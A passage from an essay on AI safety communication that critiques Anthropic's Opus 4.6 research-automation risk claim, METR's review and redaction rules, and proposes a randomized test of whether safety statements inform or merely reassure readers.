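5. Doubt: Anthropic's estimate of the chance that step 2 is mistaken, and of the risk in that case.
6. Review: METR's full list of disagreements, what METR saw, who at Anthropic approved the report, and who could have refused.
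7. Withdrawal: the result that would end the claim, and how soon Anthropic would notify the regulator.

Items 5 and 7 would be new. The public version leaves out most of item 2, where METR found the biggest gaps. Anthropic assumed without argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It also ruled out only full automation, but METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction and AI ran all the experiments.

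The first answers belong in item 3 because Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have biased the results toward lower risk. The regulator would also want to know how Anthropic chose the 16 staff. Even if they were a random sample and one in ten of all technical staff thought the model was good enough, there would be about a 19% chance (0.9^16) that none of the 16 held that opinion.

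Item 6 would show that no outsider could have refused. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, requests it, or if a report both omits important information and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded can automate AI research. Anthropic's conclusion about whether a model can automate research therefore largely determines whether anyone else has to check that conclusion.

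Some of these changes have more experimental support than others.

| Change | Support from experiments | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the harm and the evidence in concrete terms | Indirect: people responded to privacy guarantees when they read the odds of a specific harm | That this also works for catastrophic risks |
| Stating what the claim does not cover | Mixed: disclosing a limitation slightly improved calibration on some measures | That readers will notice and remember the scope |
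| Admitting that the argument could be wrong | Partial: numerical ranges cost little trust, vague words cost more | How people react to doubt about a whole argument |
| Saying who checked | Some: people's response to a seal depended on their trust in the issuer | That they care whether the checker could refuse |
| Saying what would withdraw the claim | None | All of it |

### Brevity against scope

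The public version uses more than 200 words to replace a sentence of about 20. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) examined what people gain and lose from short formats. They interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels for appliances. Each label used colours and a few figures to show an image-recognition model's accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness.

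Interviewees liked how quickly they could compare models. One compared it to shopping for a washing machine. But many misread the details. One person thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely made things up, when it actually meant that the model could withstand deliberately altered images. Another asked what a green rating meant for him. Several wanted a second page of explanations, or an interactive label that they could adjust to their own priorities.

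The label also seemed to influence what people thought about. When discussing AI in general, they mostly described good performance in terms of accuracy, but when looking at the label, they brought up energy use just as often. A safety label that shows a verdict but not its scope might likewise lead people to think about the verdict and forget to ask what it covers.

This is suggestive evidence at best. The interviewees had volunteered, none was a complete novice, and Fischer and colleagues had made the labels themselves. Still, the idea of a second page is sensible. Many people will stop at the first, so it has to be safe to read alone, unlike the Reactor Safety Study's table of risks. For Opus 4.6, the first page might read:

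> Claude Opus 4.6 probably can't do a junior researcher's job, so we think the risk that it takes over research is very low. An outside group agreed, but found our published evidence weak. This assessment does not cover newer models or other dangers.

This leaves out the survey, the veto and the condition for withdrawal, which a reader can look up. It keeps the two facts that would most change her mind, that the evidence is weak and that the claim is limited.

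### Openness against security and trade secrets

Anthropic's policy allows it to withhold material to obey the law, protect its intellectual property, prevent harm to the public or protect someone's privacy. The company promises to disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason. Outside reviewers who carry out a full review must also assess whether the redactions are reasonable.

These rules don't cover evidence that never appeared in the document. METR noted that the section on automated research had no redactions for it to judge, but relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey that the public could not see. Another public Anthropic document showed that five people had first answered differently, but METR learned only through private correspondence that one of them never gave a direct answer.

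Asking who could misuse each piece of evidence helps decide who should see it. An attacker could exploit a description of how Anthropic protects its models from theft, so only a regulator or a vetted reviewer should see it. Publishing test questions could spoil the tests, because future models might learn the answers in training. But the wording of a staff survey seems hard to misuse, and publishing it would have let outsiders notice that the lowest possible answer was "below 50%".

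Outsiders can work inside the company when real secrets are involved. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced such a scheme in November 2026 with METR and three other organisations. The scheme's protocols cover a secure workspace on site, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The publication rules matter because a favourable review is weaker evidence if the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review, but it could have vetoed publication entirely, and METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

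### Candour against the loss of deserved trust

Admitting limits can also make people distrust a system that deserves their trust. A developer with an excellent safety argument might lose customers to a rival that has a poor one and doesn't disclose its weaknesses. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to answer the same questions in the same order.

A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every AI product, so it doesn't help readers judge which ones to trust. "We asked only 16 of our own staff" is more useful, because a developer with better evidence would not have to say it. Some readers will trust Opus 4.6 less after reading that sentence, and they should, unless they also give weight to METR's agreement.

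When developers raise a risk rating, they should also explain whether they have found a new danger or become less certain. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the company's argument led to "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Someone who saw only the two ratings could not tell how much of the change came from each cause.

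That report also contained alarming disclosures that Anthropic had not been obliged to make, and thezvi had a moderately better opinion of the company after reading it. He reads such reports closely, so he may be unlike most of the public. But his reaction suggests that candour can earn trust from expert readers, on whom everyone else depends.

### A test to run before publication

Before releasing a statement, a developer can test whether it will inform people or only reassure them. The test proposed below measures whether better arguments raise trust more than worse ones.

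Researchers recruit 2,000 members of the public and randomly assign them to four groups of 500. Everyone reads about a fictional company that considers the risk from its new model very low. The three arguments have the same length, layout and tone.

| Group | What participants read about the evidence |
|---|---|
| No argument | Nothing beyond the company's conclusion |
| Irrelevant | An outside body confirmed that 100 employees found the model pleasant to work with |
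| Weak | The company asked 16 employees, who thought the model had less than an even chance of replacing a junior researcher |
| Strong | An outside body that could have blocked the release set the model 100 week-long research projects, and it completed none |

Participants then rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they are that the model could not replace a junior researcher. They also decide whether the company should be allowed to use the model without an official inspection. This decision is the closest measure of reliance when a risk falls on everyone. For a product like FinBot, researchers could let people stake real money. A few questions test whether participants understood which models the statement covers and whether anyone could have refused. Afterwards, the researchers explain that the company was fictional.

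Researchers should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. For example, the strong argument might have to raise confidence by at least 5 points more than the weak one, and the irrelevant argument by less than 5 points compared with no argument. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of 500 is about 3 points either way. The statement must meet both pass marks even at the unfavourable end of that margin.

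| Average confidence (0 to 100) | Statement that passes | Statement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 50 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | 51 | 61 |
| Weak | 56 | 62 |
| Strong | 70 | 64 |
| Strong minus weak | 14 (11 to 17) | 2 (−1 to 5) |
| Irrelevant minus no argument | 1 (−2 to 4) | 11 (8 to 14) |

A company that compared only the strong argument with no argument would conclude that both statements worked, since confidence rose by 20 points in one case and 14 in the other. But in the failing case, 11 of those 14 points came from reading that employees liked the model, so people were responding to the presence of an argument and hardly at all to its content. Decisions about inspection should show the same pattern as the confidence ratings. If the ratings follow the evidence but the decisions don't, the statement has changed little beyond what people say.

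A statement can pass and still leave people too trusting or too wary. To check this, the researchers could ask experienced evaluators to rate the strength of each argument. If the evaluators gave the strong argument a likelihood ratio of 8 and the weak one a ratio of 1.5, a reader who started at 50% should end at about 89% after the strong argument and 60% after the weak one. The readers in the passing example ended at 70% and 56%, so they moved in the right direction but were too cautious about the strong argument.

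The researchers should also test whether confidence falls when the condition for withdrawal is met. A week later, they could tell half of the strong group that the model had completed most of the projects and that the company had withdrawn its claim. That half's confidence should fall to 50 or below. If it stayed near 70, then before publishing anything, the company would need a more effective way to retract the claim.

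Companies have an incentive to misuse such a test by choosing the wording that raises trust most. An outside body should run it, register the pass marks in advance and publish every result. A developer that rewrites a failed statement should test the new version on new readers, because one of many attempts may pass by luck. If no wording passes, the developer should give the full argument to reviewers and stop using it to reassure the public.
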